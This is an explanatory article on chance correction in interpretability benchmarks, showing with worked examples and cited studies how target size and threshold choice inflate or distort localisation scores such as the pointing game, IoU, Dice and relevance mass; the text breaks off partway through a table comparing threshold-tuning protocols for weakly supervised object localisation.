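# Correcting interpretability benchmarks for chance agreement and target size

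## What do localisation scores measure, and what is a chance level?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. Its products include maps of the parts of a photograph that mattered to a classification, labels for what single neurons respond to, and diagrams of the components that carry out a task inside a network. To evaluate these products, researchers often fix a right answer in advance and measure how closely each product matches it. But a product can match by luck. If the right answer takes up half of a photograph, even a map drawn at random will overlap with a large part of it. Chance correction means estimating how much of a score is due to luck and removing that part. Other fields have long faced the same problem, especially remote sensing, where people have checked maps against the ground for decades.

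### Attribution maps and their targets

An attribution map gives each part of an input a number for its importance to the model's output. For images, the parts are pixels or square patches. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, describes the map as an array of weights, one for each pixel, and notes that researchers also call it a saliency map, an importance map or a set of relevance scores. Another common name is "heatmap", because people usually display the numbers as colours over the picture.

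Many methods can produce these numbers. Gradient methods measure how much the model's score for a class, say "dog", would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these measurements along a path from a neutral picture, often a black one, to the real one. Grad-CAM uses a layer deeper in the network, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid, and combines that layer's activations into a single map. This map may have only 7 by 7 values before software enlarges it to the size of the picture, so cells are a more convenient unit than pixels.

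The target is the region that the benchmark treats as the right answer. In photographs, it is usually a box or outline drawn by hand around an object. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) used an expert's tracing of the left ventricle in ultrasound films of the heart. For video models, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, used boxes around hands and objects, and the period when a person performs the relevant step of a procedure.

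People read a high score as evidence because they reasonably expect a model that recognises dogs to be using the dog. In the heart studies, according to Han and Kim, readers take an overlap several times the chance level as a sign that the model relies on the anatomy a clinician would look at. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, start from the observation that maps concentrate more on the labelled object when an image model can withstand small malicious changes to its input. They count this as part of what makes such models more interpretable. They also use the objects' boxes to rank attribution methods, so the same kind of score is used to judge both models and methods.

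A localisation score alone cannot show why a map misses the dog. The method may have failed to show what the model used, or the model may have used something other than the dog. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, describe classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach because they expect cows on grassland. A faithful map for such a classifier would highlight the grass and so score lower on a localisation benchmark. To avoid this problem, they built computer-generated scenes in which a model answers questions such as what material a tiny cyan sphere has. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects placed at random on a plain grey surface, so the background gives no clue to the answer and the sphere is a defensible target. Most benchmarks use real images, though, where the annotation is only a proxy for the evidence inside the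 model. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *SVD-Fusion CAM* but still use three localisation scores.

### Four counts and the scores built on them

Many localisation scores start with a threshold, and only cells above it count as highlighted. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues set the threshold at half of each map's maximum value, so the number of highlighted cells varies between maps, whereas Trędowicz and colleagues always highlight the top 25%. The highlighted share, q, is the fraction of all cells that are highlighted, and the base rate, p, is the fraction of all cells that belong to the target.

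After the cut, every cell falls into one of four groups:

| | In the target | Outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted** | hit (H) | false alarm (F) |
| **Not highlighted** | miss (M) | correct rejection (R) |

Machine learning researchers usually call these true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. For N cells in total, p = (H + M)/N and q = (H + F)/N.

Four common scores follow from the counts. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that lie in the target. Recall is the share of the target that the map highlights. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of cells that are both highlighted and in the target by the number that are either. Dice divides twice that overlap by the size of the highlighted region plus the size of the target. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is often called F1. Dice equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), which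 increases with IoU, so the two scores rank any pair of results in the same order.

In a small example, an image has 100 cells and the target covers 30 of them, so p = 0.3. A researcher cuts one attribution map of this image at two thresholds. Cut A keeps the 30 highest-scoring cells, of which 20 lie in the target. Cut B keeps the 60 highest-scoring cells, including all 30 target cells.

| | Formula | Cut A | Cut B |
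|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | H | 20 | 30 |
| False alarms | F | 10 | 30 |
| Misses | M | 10 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | R | 60 | 40 |
| Precision | H/(H + F) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Recall | H/(H + M) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| IoU | H/(H + F + M) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dice | 2H/(2H + F + M) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both cuts have an IoU of 0.50 (20/40 and 30/60), and therefore the same Dice score, so IoU alone cannot distinguish them. Cut A highlights the right amount but puts a third of it in the wrong place. Cut B covers the whole target, along with an equal amount of background.

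None of the four formulas includes correct rejections. The total number of correctly sorted cells would separate the cuts, at 80 for Cut A and 70 for Cut B. More importantly for what follows, leaving out correct rejections means the scores don't account for how much of the image the target fills. If the image had another 900 cells of empty background and neither cut highlighted any of them, every score in the table would stay the same, even though the target would fill 3% of the image instead of 30% and be much harder to find by searching blindly.

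Papers use these names inconsistently, so it is worth checking the formula. Han and Kim's "overlap" is precision in the terms above, while elsewhere "overlap" often means IoU. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, keep the four categories but define them differently. They tile four photographs into a square mosaic, two from the class under study and two from other classes. Positive importance counts as hits on the photographs of that class and as false alarms elsewhere. Negative importance counts as misses on the class's own photographs and as correct rejections elsewhere. They add up importance instead of counting cells, so the sign of each value replaces a threshold. The target fills exactly half of every mosaic, a far larger share than most objects take up in an ordinary photograph.

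### Scores that need no threshold

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring point of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, counting the point as a hit if it lies on any annotated instance of the object category in question and as a miss otherwise. They computed the proportion of hits for each category and then averaged over the categories. The advantage of the pointing game is that a map can score well without covering the whole object. Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it requires full coverage, when a classifier may need only part of the object to make its decision.

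The drawback of this simplicity is that the result depends only on the map's highest-scoring cell. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) shows two maps that both count as hits in the pointing game. A map for a zebra has 61.6% of its importance on the animal, while a map for a person has only 14.7% on the person and the rest spread over the picture. A third map, for a horse, has 64.6% of its importance on the horse but counts as a miss because its peak falls just beside the animal.

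Those percentages are a score in their own right, the mass inside the target. It is the sum of the map's values within the target divided by the sum of its values over the whole image:

mass inside the target = (importance in the target)/(total importance)

Researchers have invented this score more than once. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call it the energy-based pointing game in *Score-CAM*, and they took a score above 60% as a sign that their method's maps contained less noise. The score only makes sense for non-negative values, so researchers have to decide how to handle negative ones. Trędowicz and colleagues, for instance, count only the positive part of each map.

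Arras and colleagues proposed relevance rank accuracy alongside it. This is the fraction of the map's K highest-scoring cells that lie in the target, where K is the number of cells in the target. In the example, K is 30, so these are the same cells that Cut A selects, and the score is 20/30, or 0.67. This is also the precision and the recall of Cut A, which are equal whenever a map highlights as many cells as the target contains, because it then has as many false alarms as misses.

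Mass depends on the values in the map, not only on their order. Suppose the map in the example gives 2 units of importance to each of its top 30 cells, 1 unit to each of the next 30 and nothing to the rest. The target then holds 20 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 50 units out of 90, a mass of 0.56. If one of the top cells outside the target rises from 2 units to 20, the mass drops to 50/108, or 0.46, and the pointing game result is a miss, while rank accuracy stays at 0.67. In real maps, Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy did, which they attributed to a few outlying pixels with very high values. The attribution methods still ranked in largely the same order under both scores.

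### What a score would be by luck

A chance level is the score to expect from a result that carries no information about the target. The pointing game is the simplest case. In the example, 30 of the 100 cells lie in the target, so a cell picked at random, with every cell equally likely, is a hit with probability 30/100. Random pointing would therefore score about 30% on a benchmark of such images.

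The chance level of the pointing game, for a uniformly random point, is the base rate p, the fraction of the image that the target fills. When targets differ in size, the chance level is the average of their base rates. For example, if half the targets fill 10% of the image and half fill 50%, the chance level is 30%. This is an expected value, so individual runs of random pointing will vary around it. With 300 independent images and p = 0.3, about 19 runs in 20 would score between 25% and 35%. A score of 33% on such a benchmark is therefore very little evidence that a method beats chance, while the same score on targets that fill 5% of the image would be a strong result.

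The base rate has to come from the region that the benchmark scored. Zhang and colleagues widened every target by a margin of 15 pixels to avoid penalising coarse maps. This turns a box of 50 by 50 pixels into one of 80 by 80, which a random point is more than two and a half times as likely to hit. Raatikainen and Rahtu also enlarged their outlines before scoring, by a smaller amount.

Trędowicz and colleagues report a random control alongside their methods. On 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects, the peak of a random map fell inside a box in 44% of frames. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, reached 66%, Integrated Gradients 70%, and the best method in the comparison 90%. Layer-CAM's score is therefore only 22 percentage points above that of the random map.

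Scores can also fall below chance. In the timing test, the peak frame of a random map fell within the correct step of the procedure in 44% to 52% of clips, depending on which of three model sizes the researchers ran. Layer-CAM's peak frame did so in only 18% to 37%. A result so far below chance points to a systematic error, likely a bias toward the first frame. On a different set of videos, the same method placed its peak on the first frame in 86.7% of clips.

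Always pointing at the centre of an image, like pointing at random, uses no information about what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues tested this as a baseline in the pointing game. It scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, slightly ahead of one established attribution method at 68.1%, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO photographs. They called the game "trivial for images with large dominant objects" and added a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The centre baseline fell to 42.6% on the harder VOC images. Trędowicz and colleagues found that a fixed map of the centre won the pointing game in 70% of frames, level with Integrated Gradients. Such a map benefits from the fact that the subject is often placed in the middle.

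Any chance level therefore depends on a null model, the exact procedure that generates the uninformative results. A uniformly random point and a fixed central point are both null models, and they can give very different chance levels on the same images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues for comparing a map with the best trivial control available instead of with a random map. Han and Kim use random maps but score them with the same procedure as the real ones, whereas the usual practice is to take the target's share of the frame as the chance level. They measured a chance level for precision of 0.164 in adults and 0.124 in children, whose ventricles take up less of the grid.

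Every score defined above has a chance level, though it is not always as easy to see as the pointing game's. Raatikainen and Rahtu found that Grad-CAM maps for one standard network had 30.5% of their mass on the correct objects overall, but only 11.9% for objects covering less than a tenth of the image. Small objects may well be harder for Grad-CAM to find, but they also receive less mass by chance, and the raw percentages mix the two effects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore report the mass on the target and also divide it by the target's share of the image, a ratio they call lift.

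The same comparison applies to neurons and circuits. When researchers test whether a neuron responds to a concept such as "wheel", the examples that show a wheel are the target, and the examples that activate the neuron correspond to the highlighted cells. If 30% of the examples show a wheel, an example drawn at random has a 30% chance of showing one, whatever the neuron does. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a task, and the target is the set of components that actually perform that task.

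## How much of a score comes from the size of the target?

Target size determines the localisation score a map can get by chance, and it also changes the score of a map that does better than chance. Both effects follow from the four counts.

### What a random map scores

Suppose a computer picks qN of the N cells at random and highlights them. The target contains pN cells, and each of these has a probability q of falling among the highlighted ones, so the expected number of hits is pqN. The chance levels follow:

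- Precision divides the hits by the qN highlighted cells, which gives p.
- Recall divides the hits by the pN target cells, which gives q.
- IoU divides the hits by the number of cells in either region. That number is pN + qN − pqN, because adding the two regions counts their overlap twice. The chance level is therefore about pq/(p + q − pq).
- Dice divides twice the hits by pN + qN, which gives about 2pq/(p + q).

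Three other scores, including the pointing game, have the same chance level as precision. Relevance rank accuracy is one of them because it is precision with q equal to p. The mass inside the target is another. Every cell of a random map has the same expected importance, so the target's expected share of the importance equals its share of the cells, p. A flat map scores exactly p on this measure.

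Cut A and Cut B from the earlier example both had an IoU of 0.50 on a target with p = 0.3. Their chance levels differ:

| Score | Chance level | Cut A (q = 0.3) | Cut B (q = 0.6) | Everything highlighted (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, pointing game, mass, rank accuracy | p | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recall | q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| IoU | pq/(p + q − pq) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Dice | 2pq/(p + q) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

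Cut A's chance IoU is 0.09/0.51, or 0.18. Cut B's is 0.18/0.72, or 0.25, because a random map that highlights twice as many cells overlaps more of the target. Cut A therefore scores 0.32 above its chance level, and Cut B only 0.25 above.

A map that highlights the whole image has an IoU of exactly p, the fraction of the image that the target covers. If a dog fills 80% of a photograph, this map has an IoU of 0.80, which most readers would take as excellent localisation.

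Ecologists use IoU, which they call the Jaccard or Tanimoto coefficient, to compare the sets of sites where two species live. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that the IoU formula, pq/(p + q − pq), gives the exact average when each species occupies each site independently, with probabilities p and q. Their proof considers only sites where at least one of the species lives. Each such site has a probability of pq/(p + q − pq) of holding both, so the expected ratio is the same however many such sites there are. They subtract this value from the observed coefficient, so the result is positive when the species share more sites than chance predicts and negative when they share fewer.

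The cells of an attribution map are not highlighted independently. Requiring the map to highlight exactly 30 cells raises the average IoU in the example by only about 0.002, but clumping has a larger effect. A random patch of 30 adjoining cells tends to cover much of a compact target or none of it. Because IoU rises at an increasing rate as the overlap grows, the patches with large overlaps pull the average above the formula's value. Clumping does not change precision on average, as long as every cell is equally likely to be highlighted.

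### The same skill on a smaller target

A method with real skill also loses points when the target shrinks. Cut A highlights 20 of the 30 target cells, a true positive rate of 2/3, and 10 of the 70 background cells, a false positive rate of 1/7. With t for the first rate and f for the second, two of the scores become:

precision = pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

IoU = pt/(p + (1 − p)f)

Both contain p, so they change with the size of the target even when t and f stay the same. In the next table, t and f are fixed and only the number of target cells in a 100-cell image changes. The chance IoU is for a random map that highlights the same number of cells.

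| Target cells | Expected hits | Expected false alarms | Precision | Chance precision | IoU | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60.0 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 40.0 | 5.7 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 13.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

When the target shrinks from 30 cells to 5, IoU falls from 0.50 to 0.18 and precision from 0.67 to 0.20, even though the method still finds two thirds of the target and marks one background cell in seven. The scores fall because there are more background cells to mark by mistake and fewer target cells to find. A random map also gets an IoU of 0.18 on the 30-cell target, so readers need to know the target size to tell the two results apart.

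Raw scores favour methods tested on large targets, because large targets raise the chance score and small ones lower the score of an equally skilled method. Subtracting the chance score does not remove the effect of size. The method's margin over chance IoU is 0.08 on the largest target, 0.32 on the 30-cell target and 0.14 on the smallest. Dividing by chance favours methods tested on small targets. Lift, the ratio that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report for mass, has a maximum of 1/p, which is 20 for a 5-cell target and 1.1 for a 90-cell one. For the precisions in the table, the ratio rises from 1.1 to 4 as the target shrinks.

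The two rates do not depend on p, so one option is to score the target and the background separately. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, do something similar with a classifier whose weights they set by hand, which lets them work out what each pixel contributed. Their completeness score averages a map's error over only the pixels that influenced the class score, so a large, irrelevant background cannot dilute that error.

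Real methods' rates vary with target size. Some evidence comes from models that predict where people look in a picture, a task similar in form to attribution. *A study of parameters affecting visual saliency assessment* (Riche, Duvinage and colleagues, 2013) tested 12 of these models on photographs with large, medium and small regions of interest. One of its scores was AUROC, which has a chance level of 0.5 whatever the region's size. Most of the models scored highest on small regions, though one worked well only on large ones. A drop in IoU on small objects can therefore coincide with better detection of them. The ranking of the models also changed with region size, but only moderately. For hand-labelled regions, agreement between the three AUROC rankings was 0.74, where 1 means identical orders.

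### Boxes and outlines in one benchmark

The size of the floor matters in current work. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. One classifier was a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and the other seven were vision transformers or hybrids, which mostly pass information between patches of the image through a mechanism called attention. Two of the methods work on only one of the transformers, so there were 90 combinations of method and model. The images were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset with exact outlines of the objects, and each attribution map explained the class the model predicted.

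The researchers scored localisation in two ways. In the first, they drew the tightest box around each outline and played the pointing game on the boxes. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point should score 0.59, and the measured random baseline was 0.61. In the second, they computed the mass inside the exact outline for six of the methods. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average, so the chance level is 0.18.

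On the boxes, eight of the eleven methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92. Grad-CAM reached 1.00 on three of the transformer-type models, and its variant Grad-CAM++ did so on two of them. On the outlines, no method exceeded 0.60 on any model. The table gives both scores for three methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed for many noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance.

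| Model | Grad-CAM: box / outline | VarGrad: box / outline | SmoothGrad: box / outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.79 / 0.37 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.38 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.44 |
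| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Chance level | 0.59 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.18 |

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance on the boxes was largely an artefact of the score, since VarGrad ties with it or beats it on five of the eight models with the outlines. But VarGrad already tied or won on four of the eight with the boxes. The comparison changed only on MobileViT-v2, where a clear lead for Grad-CAM became a tie. Grad-CAM's best scores did fall, from perfect to a little over half.

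SmoothGrad and VarGrad changed places much more clearly. With the boxes, SmoothGrad was ahead on six models, level on one and behind on one. With the outlines, VarGrad was ahead on seven and level on the eighth. Target size may not be the reason, because the benchmark also changed the score, using the pointing game for the boxes and mass for the outlines. Unlike the pointing game, mass penalises importance spread thinly over the background, and SmoothGrad's maps were more spread out than VarGrad's on every model. In the video benchmark described earlier, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the boxes the same and changed only the score, and the winner still changed. One method placed its peak inside the boxes more often, while another had more of its mass there. Isolating the effect of target size would require also running the pointing game on the outlines or measuring the mass inside the boxes.

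The outline score has its own bias, against coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's. On several of these models, each value in Grad-CAM's grid covers a square 32 pixels wide in the enlarged map. Such a map cannot follow the edge of an object, so some of its mass will fall outside the outline even when it highlights the right cells.

Six of the 90 box scores are below the chance level. Random pointing on 1,000 images would score between 0.56 and 0.62 in about 19 runs out of 20, and three of the six, at 0.56 to 0.58, are within that range. The other three fall below it: Grad-CAM at 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, and Grad-CAM++ at 0.49 on ViT-B/16 and 0.44 on EfficientViT-B1. A reader who assumed a chance level of zero would take the 0.49 to mean that the method works about half the time.

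Even these margins may be less certain than they look. The paper gives a sample of 1,000 images for every score, but all 33 box scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. That would always happen with 50 images and almost never with 1,000. If those three columns come from 50 images, random pointing could score from about 0.45 to 0.73 on them, and the 0.44 would be just below that range.

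The lowest outline score, Grad-CAM's 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, is still one and a half times the chance level. Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 has 44% of its mass on the object, even though its peak lands in the box less often than a random point would. Its maps contain information about where the object is, but the highest cell is a poor summary of them.

A uniformly random point is also a weak baseline on these photographs, because the boxes tend to be central as well as large. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* reported in 2018 that always pointing at the centre of ImageNet photographs gives "surprisingly high accuracy".

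### When the target covers most of the image

The problem is more severe in satellite and aerial images because they have no background: every part of a scene belongs to some type of land cover, and a single type such as forest or farmland can fill the frame. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested five attribution methods on three collections of these images, with a random map as a baseline. They used relevance rank accuracy and the similar top-K intersection, for which the researcher chooses how many of the highest-scoring cells to check.

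If one class fills the whole image, p is 1 and every map gets a perfect score on both. Most scenes in the three collections contain more than one class, but the random maps still scored highly:

| Collection | Classes per image | Top-K: random map | Top-K: best method | Rank accuracy: random map | Rank accuracy: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 2.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
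| DeepGlobe | 1.71 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Five Billion Pixels | 2.61 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

On two of the collections, the best method's top-K score was only 3 percentage points above the random map's. On Five Billion Pixels, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer, scored 0.43, below the random map's 0.45. Grad-CAM had the best top-K score on every collection. It scored 24 points higher on DeepGlobe (0.74) than on BigEarthNet (0.50), but the random map also scored 12 points higher, half of Grad-CAM's gain. Klotz and colleagues attribute the higher scores on DeepGlobe to its having fewer classes in each image. This fits the pattern, because each class tends to cover more of the image when there are fewer classes.

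By the formulas, a uniformly random map should average p on both scores, but on DeepGlobe it averaged 0.59 on one and 0.37 on the other. If both averages cover the same targets, target size cannot explain the difference, so the cause is probably how the software selected the cases or computed the scores. A random map run through the same software as the real maps is therefore a safer baseline than p calculated by hand.

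The study also tested the scores themselves. The researchers added noise to the images or to the models' weights, sometimes enough to change the predicted class and sometimes not. A reliable score should drop when the prediction changes and stay steady when it doesn't. They combined the results into a reliability figure between 0 and 1. The two localisation scores ranked last of the ten measures, at 0.51 for top-K intersection and 0.52 for rank accuracy. The best measure, which tracks how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, reached 0.79. When one class fills the scene, a localisation score stays at 1 under any amount of noise, so it is steady when the prediction holds but fails to drop when the prediction changes. Klotz and colleagues recommend using localisation scores only with accurate reference maps, and preferably versions that account for the size of the target class.

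Target size can also change the map itself. LRP distributes a fixed total of importance, equal to the model's score for the class. In one DeepGlobe image, farmland covered a larger area than buildings, and the model gave both classes similar scores. Importance per pixel reached 0.18 for the buildings but only 0.02 for the farmland. Scaling each map separately gives both the same maximum, but a few extreme pixels can then dominate the fainter map.

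### Averaging over targets of different sizes

A benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of images, so the chance level has to be averaged the same way. For precision, mass and the pointing game, this means averaging the base rates, but chance IoU has to be computed for each image and then averaged. In the earlier mix, half the targets fill 10% of the image and half fill 50%. If every map highlights 30% of the image, the chance IoU is 0.08 for the small targets and 0.23 for the large ones, an average of 0.16. Putting the average target size of 30% into the formula instead gives 0.18, which is too high.

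The score also depends on whether it is averaged over images or over object categories. *There and Back Again* (2020) follows the original pointing game in averaging over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. If 100 images show buses that fill half the frame and 10 show birds that fill a tenth, random pointing scores 46% averaged over images but 30% averaged over categories. In this example, a paper that averaged its methods' scores over categories but its random baseline over images would make the methods look worse than they are.

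Some benchmarks pool the cells of all images before computing a score, which gives large targets more weight. Suppose one image has a target of 60 cells and another has a target of 5. Method X finds the large target perfectly and highlights 5 wrong cells in the other image. Method Y finds half of the large target and all of the small one, with no false alarms.

| | IoU, large target | IoU, small target | Mean of the two | IoU of pooled cells |
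|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Method Y | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Method Y wins if each image counts equally, and Method X wins if each cell does. Both averages are valid, but they measure different things, so readers need to know which one a benchmark used.

The same thing happens within a single image that contains several objects. In *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection*, Bao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that mark the objects that stand out in a picture. They showed that common scores for this task are sums over the image's separate regions, each weighted by its size. A model that correctly marks the lorry in front can miss a distant traffic light and still score almost as well. They propose scoring each region separately and weighting all regions equally. Each object then counts the same, but the chance level for IoU or precision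 is still lower for the traffic light than for the lorry.

Reporting small targets separately avoids some of this mixing. The harder subset of the pointing game limits the total area of all objects of the class to a quarter of the image. Total area is the right quantity because a point on any of the objects counts as a hit. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) gives results for 457 boxes from the PASCAL VOC photographs, 160 of them in the harder subset. On the full set, Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with the game, scored 77.1%, against 69.6% for always pointing at the centre. On the harder subset, the scores were 56.6% and 42.4%. The method's score fell by 20.5 points, but its lead over the centre almost doubled, from 7.5 points to 14.2.

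## What does the threshold decide, and do threshold-free curves avoid the problem?

The threshold sets the highlighted share, q, and the chance level of IoU rises with q. Two papers that use the same images and the same metric can therefore have different chance levels if their thresholds differ.

### Common rules for cutting a map

The simplest rule keeps a fixed share of the cells, such as the top 25% in the video benchmark of Trędowicz and colleagues. Every map then highlights the same amount, so the chance level is easy to calculate, but the rule also caps the score. If the target covers 5% of the image, even a perfect map highlights five times too much, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.05/0.25, or 0.20.

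Another rule keeps every cell above some fraction of the map's maximum. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six papers that set this fraction at 20%, but Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, checked papers and code and found that one of the six, CutMix, used 15%. Other methods in their survey searched for a good value or did not discuss it. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), a study of radar images, settled on 45%. At 30% the boxes took in too much background, and at higher thresholds they covered only part of the object. The best value also varied from image to image.

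Under this rule, the highlighted share depends on the values in the map. Suppose again that the example map gives 2 units to each of its top 30 cells, 1 unit to each of the next 30 and nothing to the rest. A threshold at 20% of the maximum keeps 60 cells (Cut B), and one at 75% keeps 30 (Cut A). If one cell outside the target rises from 2 units to 20, both thresholds keep only that cell, and the IoU is 0. The chance level also depends on the values. For a random map with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold at 50% of the maximum keeps about half the cells, and one at 20% keeps about four fifths.

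A third option is to highlight as many cells as the target contains, as relevance rank accuracy does. *VAE-Inf* (2026) applies the same rule to credit card fraud. Fraudulent payments make up 0.17% of the data, so it flags the 0.17% of payments with the highest scores. Under this rule every method highlights the correct number of cells, so the score depends only on which cells it highlights.

Finally, researchers can try many thresholds and report the one that scores best on the test set. The table gives the chance IoU under each rule for a target that covers 30% of the image.

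| Rule | Share a random map highlights | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% of cells | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| As many cells as the target has | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Above half the maximum (evenly spread values) | about 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Above 20% of the maximum (evenly spread values) | about 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Best threshold on the test set | 1.00 | 0.30 |

### Why the best threshold raises the chance level

The chance IoU, pq/(p + q − pq), increases with q and reaches p at q = 1. A random map therefore scores best when the cut keeps everything. On the 30% target, keeping everything raises its score from 0.18 to 0.30 without adding any information. The example map has an IoU of 0.50 at both of its cuts, so its lead over chance shrinks from 0.32 at Cut A to 0.20 when the random map also gets its best cut.

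Choosing the best threshold for each image separately raises the chance level a little further, because the lowest-ranked cells of a random map sometimes all lie outside the target. A threshold chosen using the target can then exclude those cells without losing any of the target.

Tuning the threshold on a separate validation set prevents overfitting to the test images, but it doesn't fix this problem. A random map scores highest on the validation images when the threshold keeps the whole image, so the same threshold keeps the whole image at test time too. The chance level has to come from random maps whose thresholds are tuned in the same way as those of the real maps.

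For a map that does better than chance, the best threshold depends on the target's size. At the example's true and false positive rates, Cut B has the higher IoU on a 60-cell target (0.78 against 0.61), while Cut A has the higher IoU on a 5-cell target (0.18 against 0.11). In ordinary classification, *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) reports that when positive cases are rare, thresholds that maximise IoU and several similar scores produce low true positive rates. The best-scoring cut may therefore miss much of a small target.

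### When the threshold changes the ranking

The clearest evidence that thresholds affect comparisons between methods comes from weakly supervised object localisation. In this task, a model learns only from image labels such as "duck" but must locate the duck. Most methods build on class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. They keep the pixels of the map that score above a threshold and draw a box around them. The box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box reaches a set level, often 0.5.

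Later methods tried to spread CAM's maps over more of the object and reported large gains. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3%. Choe and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold can give "a false sense of improvement". A flatter map has more cells above 20% of its maximum, so it produces a larger box, even if lowering the threshold on the original CAM map would have given the same box.

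To test this, Choe and colleagues re-ran CAM and five later heatmap methods on three datasets and three types of network, using the best threshold for each combination. CAM averaged 64.5%, and the later methods scored between 0.5 and 3.7 points lower. The vanished gains can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because the researchers also equalised the amount of labelled data used for tuning, standardised the training and stopped counting classification errors as localisation errors.

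One of their checks comes closer to isolating the threshold. They normally rescaled each map so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1 before applying the threshold. For this check, they repeated the evaluation after only dividing each map by its maximum. Both scalings preserve the order of the pixels within an image, but switching between them can change how many pixels pass in each image because the whole dataset shares one threshold. On ImageNet, Hide-and-Seek (HaS), which hides random patches during training, fell from first of the six methods to fifth, while ADL, which drops the most informative regions, rose from fifth to first. These rank changes reflect small differences, since both methods stayed within about a point of CAM under either scaling.

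The best-threshold rule also produced a high baseline. Choe and colleagues scored a fixed blob in the centre of every image, and it reached 48.9% on ImageNet, against 62.4% for CAM. This is partly because the lowest threshold turns any map into a box around the whole image, and that box's IoU equals the share of the image that the true box fills. At that threshold, any map therefore succeeds on every image whose object box covers at least half the frame. The score still depends on a threshold chosen with the test answers, although *MinMaxCAM* calls this kind of score "threshold-free".

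Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues object in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) that nobody would have those answers in practice. They compared thresholds tuned on the test set with thresholds tuned on validation images. People drew the validation boxes in one version, and in another the boxes came from Selective Search, an algorithm that proposes regions by grouping similar pixels. The table gives the percentage of successes on ImageNet for six methods.

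| Method | Human boxes: test threshold | Human boxes: validation threshold | Selective Search: test threshold | Selective Search: validation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-CAM | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| ADL | 65.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 49.6 |
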